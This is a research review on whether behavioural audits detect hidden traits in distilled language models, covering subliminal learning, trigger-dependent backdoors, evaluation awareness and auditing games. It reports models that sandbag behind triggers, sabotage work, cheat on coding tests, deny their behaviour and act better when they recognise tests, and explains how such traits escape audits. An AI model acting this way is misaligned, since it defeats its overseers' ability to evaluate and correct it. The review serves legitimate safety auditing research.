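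The cue can also be hard to guess. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested or expected, so that training pushes the model less towards adopting the behaviour in general. The team tried this on training data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never said that their name was Hitler without a system prompt, but said so nearly every time when given the training instruction. Some also gave the name when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", or when told to be funny while roleplaying. Under the instruction to be funny, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models.

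### How far these results apply to distillation

The models in these experiments were fine-tuned on deliberately bad data and did not inherit a trait from a teacher. A person reading the recipes could have found the poison, but the number sequences in the owl experiment contain nothing comparable. We therefore can't use the percentages above to estimate how often standard tests miss a trait that a student has inherited.

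However, this explanation applies whoever wrote the examples. A teacher that gives bad advice only about shipping would produce mostly good answers and a few bad ones on a recognisable subject, the same structure as the fish recipes. Sequence distillation on those answers could plausibly give the student the same confined misalignment, and a general test would miss it for the same reason.

In two further experiments that were closer to distillation, Dubiński and colleagues trained one model on text that another had written. They told Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained GPT-4.1 on those answers with the same instruction in place. When they later gave GPT-4.1 that instruction and asked the eight general questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong training answers itself.

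In the other experiment, the student was DeepSeek-V3.1 and the teacher was again Qwen3-32B. Under the training instruction, the student gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers that Qwen gave without reasoning first, but only 3.1% of the time after training on answers that came with Qwen's full reasoning. The team suggests that the reasoning lowers the rate because Qwen writes in it that the user wants a wrong answer, so the student learns an innocent explanation along with the behaviour. Part of the drop has another cause, because the rate was still only 6.3% when the team deleted the reasoning and kept just the answers that followed it.

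Even here, the teacher answered wrongly because someone told it to, and the broad misalignment first appeared in the student. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the students did inherit misalignment from their teacher. Dubiński and colleagues point out that these students, too, gave more misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the training data.

### When the test uses a different system prompt

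In distillation, the most important cue may be the system prompt, which people rarely think of as part of the data. The Qwen students that mostly stopped favouring wolves without their standard system prompt came from a larger experiment, in which Nief and colleagues used the same three system prompts in training and testing. Each figure below is the share of answers that mentioned wolves, for students with the same LoRA settings.

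| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Almost any auditor would misjudge the student in the middle row. The natural way to test a Qwen model is with Qwen's own prompt, and under that prompt the student mentions wolves in fewer than one answer in a hundred. Under the ChatGPT prompt it mentions them nearly every time. The team asked 50 questions 100 times each, so the low figure is not due to a small sample.

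The table also shows why the baseline has to be measured under the same prompt as the student. Students trained with other prompts mentioned wolves about 19% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt but only 1% or 2% of the time under the Qwen prompt. The prompt itself probably changes how often any version of the model mentions wolves. An auditor who compared a student under one prompt with a placebo student under another could therefore find a trait that isn't there or miss a real one.

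Nief and colleagues then traced the trait largely to one word, the name "Qwen" in the system prompt. LoRA's added weights normally act on every token, but the team switched them on and off for individual tokens. The student kept most of its preference when the weights were active only on "Qwen", and lost almost all of it when they were active everywhere except on that word.

Other constant features can also trigger the trait. When the team trained with an empty system prompt, some students still acquired a weaker preference. It depended on the standard markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, since nothing else was common to training and testing. Ordinary tests include those markers, so they can reveal such a preference, but an auditor who gives the student plain text without them may be removing the trigger.

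Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, which may make the findings above less relevant. They base this on how strongly the effect depends on LoRA's rank, which controls how many weights the method adds. Under the Qwen prompt, the wolf rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The best rank also differed between animals. It was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

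*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* interprets the dependence on low-rank training differently. The student models learned to imitate a fixed shift in the teacher's activity even when the researchers had picked it at random and it had no meaning. Under full training this imitation was weaker and less consistent, but it did not vanish. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. Students picked up the shift when trained with Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. On this account, the student learns the shift by a general process, and the training settings determine whether it learns the shift strongly enough to change its answers.

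Tang and colleagues' results with full training favour the second interpretation, but an auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute. A trait that is a by-product of the training method is still a trait of the resulting model, and Nief and colleagues themselves note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. The original owl experiment got its strong, consistent results using OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The artefact claim is more useful to the developer doing the distilling, because it suggests that changing the training method could reduce the risk. But the LoRA rank that suppresses one trait may be the best one for transmitting another.

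### An owl preference after ten generations

A mismatched prompt might weaken an inherited trait or only stop it from showing. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, examined the students' internals to find out which. They studied lineages, chains of models in which each model learns from the previous one's output.

Researchers gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls by training them on 90 short exchanges. Each copy then wrote number sequences, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the sequences that contained only digits and punctuation. That student wrote numbers to train the next, and so on for ten generations. Under Qwen's standard prompt, the three starting teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their immediate students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned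 owls in 300 answers.

With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it mentioned them three times in 180. The starting teachers mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers with an empty system prompt. Distillation turned a preference that showed with or without the training prompt into one that showed almost only with it. Vo and colleagues found the same split in the first generation, so it doesn't take a long chain of distillation to produce it. A developer who found the trait in a teacher but not in its student, testing both in the same context, might naturally but wrongly conclude that the student had not inherited it.

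For the internal measurement, the researchers recorded how owl training had moved the activity of the other two lineages' teachers away from the original model's. They then measured how far a student had moved in the same direction. Under the empty prompt, all three tenth-generation students had moved that way on all 20 test questions, about 27% as far as their teachers. A lineage that started from a teacher with no owl preference showed essentially no movement.

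They also took the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activity. With an empty prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, while the student itself mentioned none. The same procedure with the control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The added difference was close in size to the activity it altered, so the result shows that the student's training left behind something capable of producing mentions of owls, but not that the student would mention them by itself with an empty prompt.

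The results also call for caution because the experiment covers one harmless trait in one small model, with LoRA on the attention layers only. The researchers picked two of the three starting teachers because most of those teachers' output passed the filter. The test counted only the word "owl" and its close variants, so it would have missed students starting to favour hawks under the empty prompt.

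### When the student acquires a related trait

Students often pick up something close to the teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. A search for the letters "wolf" misses "wolverine", and because a wolverine is not a kind of wolf, it is unclear how to count such an answer.

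Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this systematically. They took 30 traits of one kind, for example 30 favourite colours, and trained a separate student for each. Then they measured how every student's training had changed its probability of giving each of the 30 answers. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the entry in their table is

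SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ probability of z′ after training ÷ probability of z′ before training ].

Suppose a student's teacher strongly preferred emerald and, using invented figures, that the student's probability of answering "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, while its probability of answering "green" rises from 5% to 20%. The gains in log probability are log 3 ≈ 1.1 for emerald and log 4 ≈ 1.4 for green. An auditor who tested only for emerald would see a rise of just 0.2 percentage points.

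Something like this happened with the real emerald teacher, whose student gained more for green than for emerald. Zhao and Zhong trained students in 30 set-ups, which produced 900 pairs of teacher and student. The set-ups covered colours, cities and animals, five model families, and several kinds of training data, including numbers, chemical symbols, code and worked mathematics problems. In 678 pairs (75%), at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, at least one such answer came from the same group as the trait, such as another shade of green or another city in the same region.

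Another answer came out on top in 75% of cases, but the teacher's own trait won in the other 25%, compared with about 3% if training had raised all 30 answers at random. So a good deal of the transfer is specific to the teacher's trait. Transfer was also stronger within groups than between them in all 30 set-ups. Students therefore inherit a trait similar to the teacher's much more reliably than they inherit the exact trait.

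Zhao and Zhong found that students first shifted towards a family of related traits and later became more specific. So a student trained only briefly on its teacher's outputs may have a less specific version of the trait, which a narrowly worded question is likely to miss.

For colours, the auditor can easily solve this by asking about all of them and looking for any change from a placebo student. An auditor with access to the teacher can also predict part of the pattern. The auditor measures how the trait instruction shifts the teacher's activity, adds a fraction of that shift to the original model and sees which answers become more likely. Across twelve set-ups with Qwen2.5, the correlation between these predictions and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81.

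The neighbours of a dangerous trait are harder to identify. A teacher that cheats on coding tests might produce a student that exaggerates its results, cuts corners in research or flatters whoever marks its work. Nobody has published a comparable table for such traits. Zhao and Zhong studied only simple preferences in students that shared their teacher's starting weights.

### When the model recognises a test

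Models can often tell that a prompt comes from a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers do much of their safety training on artificial scenarios, and a model may learn good behaviour that depends partly on a scenario looking artificial. This would be the reverse of conditional misalignment, since the cue would trigger good behaviour instead of bad.

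It has become common for AI models to recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

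Such remarks reveal only some of the cases in which a model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found about as many of them as in earlier models. But a tool that translates the model's internal activity into plain language also revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. In some of these cases the model behaved well. In others it failed, even though it had apparently taken the scenario for a test of whether it would refuse a request or resist an unauthorised action.

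cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures for the next model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded from the internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is reasonable, because a choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal, a more careful answer or a careless one.

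Experiments that vary whether a model is told it is being tested are more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding that line reduced the cheating rate of Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds, successive versions of a model can differ greatly in how well their test results predict their behaviour outside tests.

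Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found almost the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially improved their results when the information was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

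The two findings may fit together. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour described the test as a measure of behaviour, which comes close to revealing its purpose. A model may cheat to succeed if it mistakes a safety test for a test of skill, but may refrain if it guesses the real purpose. If so, an auditor would need to know what the model thinks the test is for, which is harder to establish than whether it has noticed a test.

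Researchers can also suppress the recognition directly. They identify the internal activity that goes with thoughts such as "this looks fake", reduce it and rerun the tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Reducing the activity associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, similar experiments on that model increased its cooperation with human misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

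These results suggest that test recognition had inflated some scores, at least for misuse. One weakness of the method is that activity representing suspicious content helps a model detect harmful requests as well as tests. A model that loses this activity might help with more misuse because it no longer detects that a request is harmful. That would also explain why misuse changed more than deception did.

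There seem to be no published measurements of test recognition in distilled students, or of whether a student inherits its teacher's response to tests. It could, because when a teacher's reasoning includes remarks such as "this scenario is probably fictional", a student trained on that reasoning has direct examples to copy. A student could also learn the date confusion that Google DeepMind found in Gemini, and treat a real document as invented because it doubts that the year is 2026. The rapid change in Chinese models could have come partly from training on the outputs of American ones, but better reasoning or the growing amount of text about AI tests on the internet could also have contributed, and the trend alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

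A small student might inherit its teacher's tendency to behave differently in tests but be worse than the teacher at recognising them. It would then change its behaviour only in obvious tests, and more realistic ones would reveal the trait. Comparing the student with a placebo student helps little here, because if both behave well whenever they recognise a test, they will look the same even if they would differ in ordinary use.

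### Varying the tests to cover more contexts

These are largely failures of narrow testing. A broader audit would have asked the recipe model about fishing trips, tried the wolf student with several system prompts and included bees in its list of animals. In every experiment described so far, the researchers did eventually bring out the trait by behavioural testing, but they knew where to look because they had designed the training themselves.

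Without that knowledge, a tester has many contexts to cover. Thirty system prompts, fifty topics and ten answer formats make 15,000 combinations. Asking eight questions 100 times in each would take 12 million answers, and might still miss the wording that triggers the trait. Dubiński and colleagues think that somebody who doesn't know the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that an exhaustive search may not be practical. As partial solutions, they suggest broadening the standard tests as far as possible and using tools that search for odd behaviour based on how the training data is structured. The second requires access to that data.

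A developer who distils a student does have most of this information. The results on system prompts suggest an easy precaution, which is to test the student with the exact prompt, markers and format of its training data, as well as those that customers will use. This would have exposed both the wolf students and the tenth generation of owl students. The developer can also draw test questions from the training topics, although nobody would have derived "Never adopt any unexpected characters" from an instruction to do the opposite.

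Test contexts can also come from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes conversations that users had with a recent model, removes identifying details and replays them with the new model answering. This is meant to cover more situations, in realistic proportions, and to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. With enough conversations, the sample would include fishing trips, requests for Python strings and whatever system prompts customers write. The auditor would not have to guess the cue if it occurred often enough in ordinary use, but a planted trigger generally wouldn't occur that often.

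This requires records of real use, which outside auditors usually lack. OpenAI acknowledges that companies can rarely share private conversations with independent researchers, so the best evidence about a model often depends on data that only its developer has. An auditor who receives a finished student from someone else may also lack the training data. Even when records are available, they describe how people used an earlier model. If the developer releases the student's weights, anyone can run it with a system prompt that doesn't appear in those records.

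## How often do auditors find a trait that was planted?

The most direct way to learn how much a behavioural audit misses is to run it on models with known traits. In an auditing game, one team plants a trait in a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. If the auditors find the trait in six models out of ten, their audit's estimated sensitivity for traits of that kind is 60%. Some games also include models with no planted trait, to measure how often auditors report a trait that isn't there.

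Measured success rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Auditors usually find traits that show in ordinary conversation, and they can find traits tied to a topic if they happen to ask about that topic. They have rarely identified a narrow trigger from a model's outputs alone.

### The first auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game that most later work builds on, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even when users would not want the high-scoring answer. To do this, they trained it on documents about invented faults in these graders, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The model then put chocolate into dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to hide the objective when asked about it.

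Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the answers, and it failed. An auditor who receives a finished student from someone else is most like the fourth team, but one team's failure on one model is weak evidence about how often such audits fail.

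People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes how to avoid this problem by using AI agents as the auditors. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The most useful tools were the search of the training data and the reading of internal activity, neither of which is available in a behavioural audit.

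Anthropic also built a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the large number of possibly worrying transcripts it produced. A reader pointed out that it missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: deliberately poor work on research and cheating on coding tests.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

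A handful of models is too few to show how auditors' success depends on the trait or on how it was trained in. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions, making 56 models. The behaviours range from flattering the user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. A version of Claude instructed to show the behaviour wrote the answers, so this is a form of sequence distillation, although the trait is obvious in the data. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that has the behaviour. In the tests, a system prompt identifies every model as PRISM-4.

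Many of these models described their behaviour when asked directly. The researchers therefore collected the questions that led to these admissions, rewrote the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. A stricter version used a method called KTO, which also trains the model away from the original admissions. Both versions made admissions much rarer, and KTO reduced them further.

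The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. The run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them to be right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

Three of the tools are unusual ways of getting output from a model. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. In text completion, it continues raw text with no chat markers. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once.

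| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier red-teaming by Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
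| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The three best tools need only the model's outputs, which seems to favour behavioural audits, but the ranking partly reflects how the agent used the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one input at a time, the agent never used it, whereas the batch versions ran many inputs for it. The tools that read internal activity returned long and noisy results, from which the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion. For a model that cheats on impossible coding tasks, one such tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made some models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents will make fuller use of what the tools reveal.

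How a model was trained affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training to deny their behaviour, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stricter training. On the latter models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

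The 58.0% for batched text completion may therefore overstate how often the method would find a trait in a distilled student. On models trained on documents, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs after the milder denial training and 82.6% after the stricter kind, so the average for models trained on conversations was about 31%. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may well write something similar when given raw text to continue. A distilled student has learned from a teacher's answers, so it is closer to the group with the lower figure.

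An auditor's success rate also depends on the material it is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different resources for testing coding agents, such as a library of codebases to browse, and compared the scores for harmful compliance, cheating and sycophancy. It concludes that the results can depend on the auditor's context. A success rate from one set-up may therefore not hold for another, even with the same auditor and target.

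### Were the conditional behaviours harder to find?

About half of the AuditBench behaviours are clearly conditional. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the output appears to be intended as training data. Others invent citations when asked for sources on AI safety, write exploitable reward functions, cheat on impossible coding tasks, favour Russia in policy discussions, or criticise AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

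With chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, all of which show in ordinary answers. Opposition to AI regulation was much harder to find. The agent found it in only one of 16 runs on one of the easier models, which was trained on documents and had the milder denial training. The agent also rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

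But a trait that appears only under a certain condition isn't always hard to find. The agent identified one such trait, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, probably because animals come up easily and the model's concern for them is obvious. Agreeing with users who are wrong also requires a particular situation, and the agent found that behaviour in only 17 of 64 runs. It found it in 41 runs when given summaries of Petri's conversations, which run over several turns. How many ordinary questions meet the condition seems to matter more than whether there is one.

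The batch tools helped with several conditional behaviours by letting the agent test more cases. Batched prefilling and batched text completion each raised the success rate for opposition to regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 15 of 16. For favouritism towards Anthropic, batched user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When these models wrote the user's message, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked the same questions while posing as employees of different AI companies, and got different answers depending on the company.

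Those conditions are all recognisable subjects or kinds of user. A varied set of a hundred prompts has a fair chance of including one about AI law, but almost no chance of including a particular nonsense string.

### Games with narrow triggers

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a trait with a condition that is much harder to meet. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The three models encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user expressed no such views or the views favoured a different politician.

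The researchers then audited the models, giving the auditor different amounts of inside knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, it knew that these might include a secret loyalty. At the third, it also knew the condition but not the politician. At each level, the researchers questioned each model in five ways, including direct questions and prefilling, and took 30 answers from each. They did the same with a version trained only on examples of the loyalty, and with three more trained on data that included a small share of those examples. None of the 3,150 answers from the seven models at the first three levels revealed the loyalty.

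The loyalty began to show when the auditor knew the politician's name. Direct questions then revealed it in 7% to 17% of answers from the four main models, so an auditor who read all 30 answers would probably see it several times. The models with diluted training data revealed it in at most one answer in 30, although they followed it in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations. Petri held 300 conversations with these models, across all levels of auditor knowledge, and brought out the behaviour in three, all when it had been given both the politician's name and the condition.

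Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could in principle try every plausible politician with every plausible condition, but at about 20 conversations per combination, this quickly becomes impractical. The results would also need to be compared with those from an untrained model. With full knowledge, Petri got loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in 70% with the untrained model of the same size.

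A public contest gives rougher evidence of how well people find planted traits. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street offered access to three models with backdoors. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes them as versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and reports partial success on some of them using methods that examine a model's internals, after prompting had failed.

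Jane Street later published the results, which tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved a separate warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully solved the first of the three main models, but nobody fully solved the other two, even though the contest was open and entrants knew for certain that each model had a backdoor. We can't calculate a success rate from these counts without knowing how many people tried. The warm-up was easier than Jane Street had intended because its backdoor often went off when a user merely mentioned pi. Such spillover can help auditors find a backdoor, but it isn't reliable.

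### Games that include harmless models

In the games so far, the auditor knew or could safely assume that the model had a hidden trait. Someone testing a distilled student doesn't know whether it has one, so an audit that reports a hidden trait in every model is no use to them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from the UK's AI Security Institute in which auditors were given five models. Two of them were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do, and in both this depended on a trigger. One, code-named Cedar, answered like a much weaker model unless a string of unused special tokens came before the system prompt. The other, Oak, did badly on hacking exercises when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces, but performed normally when it was indented by two. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had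 odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

After 160 hours, mostly spent reading transcripts and trying different prompts, the auditors got one model out of five right. They correctly flagged Oak as harmful, but they also flagged all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, the other harmful model, fit for release. Calling every model harmless would have got three right. In a second phase, when they could also train the models, they got two right.

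Cedar was itself a distilled student, trained to match the probabilities of a small Llama model whenever the password was missing. Its wrong answers therefore looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, and no single transcript looked suspicious. Taylor and colleagues found that this kind of imitation hid sandbagging better than training on the outputs of a model instructed to do badly. They also warn that ten models, including five from an easier practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

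In the most successful auditing game so far, the planted traits depended on context but were not concealed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless models. They told a model to sabotage the company's work, recorded its answers, removed the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained a copy of the model on what was left. The student learned sabotage from its teacher's outputs, many of which visibly contained it.

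The automated auditor Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each of five models, three of which were saboteurs. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated audit alone exposed only one saboteur. It flagged the sabotage in almost all of the transcripts where it occurred, but the averages and the overall summary obscured these cases because all five models also misbehaved in vaguer ways.

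The human auditor had some advantages that may not be available elsewhere. The saboteur models damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to see the sabotage. Some of them wrote about their goal in their private reasoning, and nobody had trained them to conceal it. Even so, the audit found sabotage in models that sabotaged customers' coding work less than 1% of the time. An auditor can find a rare trait if each instance is flagrant and the auditor reads the right transcripts.

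### Asking the student

Asking a model whether it has a hidden trait would take much less work, but it achieves little with a teacher that denies everything. A student, however, may inherit the trait without fully inheriting the denial. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) uses this idea to try to expose the teacher, but its results are also relevant to what a developer can learn by questioning a student.

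The teachers were the 14 AuditBench models that had trained on documents and had the milder training in denial. Each answered a collection of everyday requests. The student, the original Llama 3.3 70B, trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 20 most likely next tokens at each position. The team then asked the student 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other assistants, took four answers to each, and counted the answers that described the teacher's behaviour.

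The test used three system prompts. The first contained only the model's name, the second included a request to be open about a secret goal, and the third included an order to state its goal and never deny having one. The students' figures are the best of 35 checkpoints (copies saved during training), which gives them an unfair advantage over a teacher tested once. The middle column below corrects for this by estimating the best result a teacher would get by luck in 35 tests.

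| System prompt during the test | Teacher, one test | Teacher, expected best of 35 | Student, best of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only a name | 4.4% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Asks for openness about a secret goal | 6.9% | 9.5% | 40.2% |
| Orders the model to state its goal | 21.8% | 26.3% | 64.7% |

To test whether the students had learned about the behaviour just by seeing it in the teacher's answers, Prasanna and colleagues removed every training example that an AI judge marked as showing it, then trained new students on the remaining text. They used sampled text because the teacher's probabilities could still have reflected the behaviour after filtering. The rate of admissions didn't change significantly. One of the behaviours is to become more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, which single answers can't show. Students of that teacher still described it in over 80% of answers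 under the third prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

A smaller student, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, described the behaviour in 18% of answers under the third prompt, much less often than the main students and slightly less often than the teachers. The 8B model also started from different weights, so this result doesn't show that its size was the cause. A 70B model that shared the teacher's pretraining but not its later training reached 63%, almost as high as the main students. The difference is therefore likelier to come from the starting point than from size, as in the owl experiment.

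For some behaviours, admissions rose early in training and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues think the student first learns about the behaviour and only later learns to deny it. In support of this, the fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained to deny anything. A developer who questions only the finished student could therefore miss an admission that an earlier checkpoint would have made, so it would be sensible to keep some checkpoints and question those too.

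The method worked badly with teachers that had gone through the stricter denial training. These teachers admitted their behaviour in 0.3% of answers, and their students admitted it in 7%. The team's preferred explanation is that these teachers have less access to their own behaviour and so have little knowledge of it to pass on, but the team can't rule out that the students learned stronger denial. The team also doesn't expect questioning to reveal a backdoor, because a model can respond to a trigger without being able to describe it. When the team distilled a model with a well-known backdoor on data that never triggered it, the student didn't inherit the backdoor at all.

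Auditors did find some behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. Students described hidden messages in technical output and made-up citations on AI safety, neither of which appears in most conversations. So auditors can find a conditional behaviour if the model has some knowledge of it. But the students' descriptions were often slightly wrong. The student whose teacher favours Anthropic's researchers frequently claimed to favour all AI safety researchers, much as students of a teacher that loves emeralds came to prefer green.

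The judge in these tests knew which behaviour to look for. To test an auditor without that knowledge, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some of the answers and asked it to name the hidden behaviour, if there was one. Given three answers under the third prompt, it identified at least the general subject 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. Given 50 answers, it identified the exact behaviour less often for students (49%) than for teachers (62%).

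The auditor also raised many false alarms. The team made a placebo student by distilling from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the auditor read 50 answers that this student gave under the third prompt, it concluded only 18% of the time that nothing was hidden, and only 8% of the time for the untrained Llama model. It usually reported a wish to maximise user engagement, which the model had made up because the prompt forbade it to deny having a goal. Even when the prompt gave only a name, the auditor concluded just 53% of the time that the untrained model had nothing hidden. Its instructions were to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even on weak evidence, so a more cautious auditor would probably do better.

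False alarms are a smaller problem for a named trait. The placebo student's false-alarm rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours and 16.5% for each of the other two, self-promotion and emotional bonding, though much of that was already present in the untrained model. An admission of a specific, unusual trait is therefore useful evidence if a placebo student doesn't make the same one. But it is evidence of what the student can describe, and the experiment didn't measure how often the students behaved as they said they did. A denial is much weaker evidence, because even with the most forceful prompt and the best checkpoint, about a third of the answers revealed nothing, and the students of one teacher never described its behaviour correctly.

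### From planted traits to inherited ones

Researchers tend to plant traits they can describe in a sentence, because a judge has to decide whether a guess is right. They also make sure the trait is strong. Every AuditBench model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. An inherited trait can be much fainter, like the gains of less than one percentage point that Tang and colleagues measured in some students. An audit that finds a strong trait half the time could almost always miss a faint version. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models.

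The training method could bias the estimates in either direction. Planting a trait by narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say this may make the trait easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Training can also introduce unintended behaviour. In the first version of AuditBench, a fault in the data caused many of the KTO models to follow their answers with an invented user's reply, and the team had to retrain them and repeat the experiments. Some tools succeed by getting a model to reproduce something like its training text, but a student that acquired its preference for owls from number sequences would presumably reproduce number sequences rather than text about owls.

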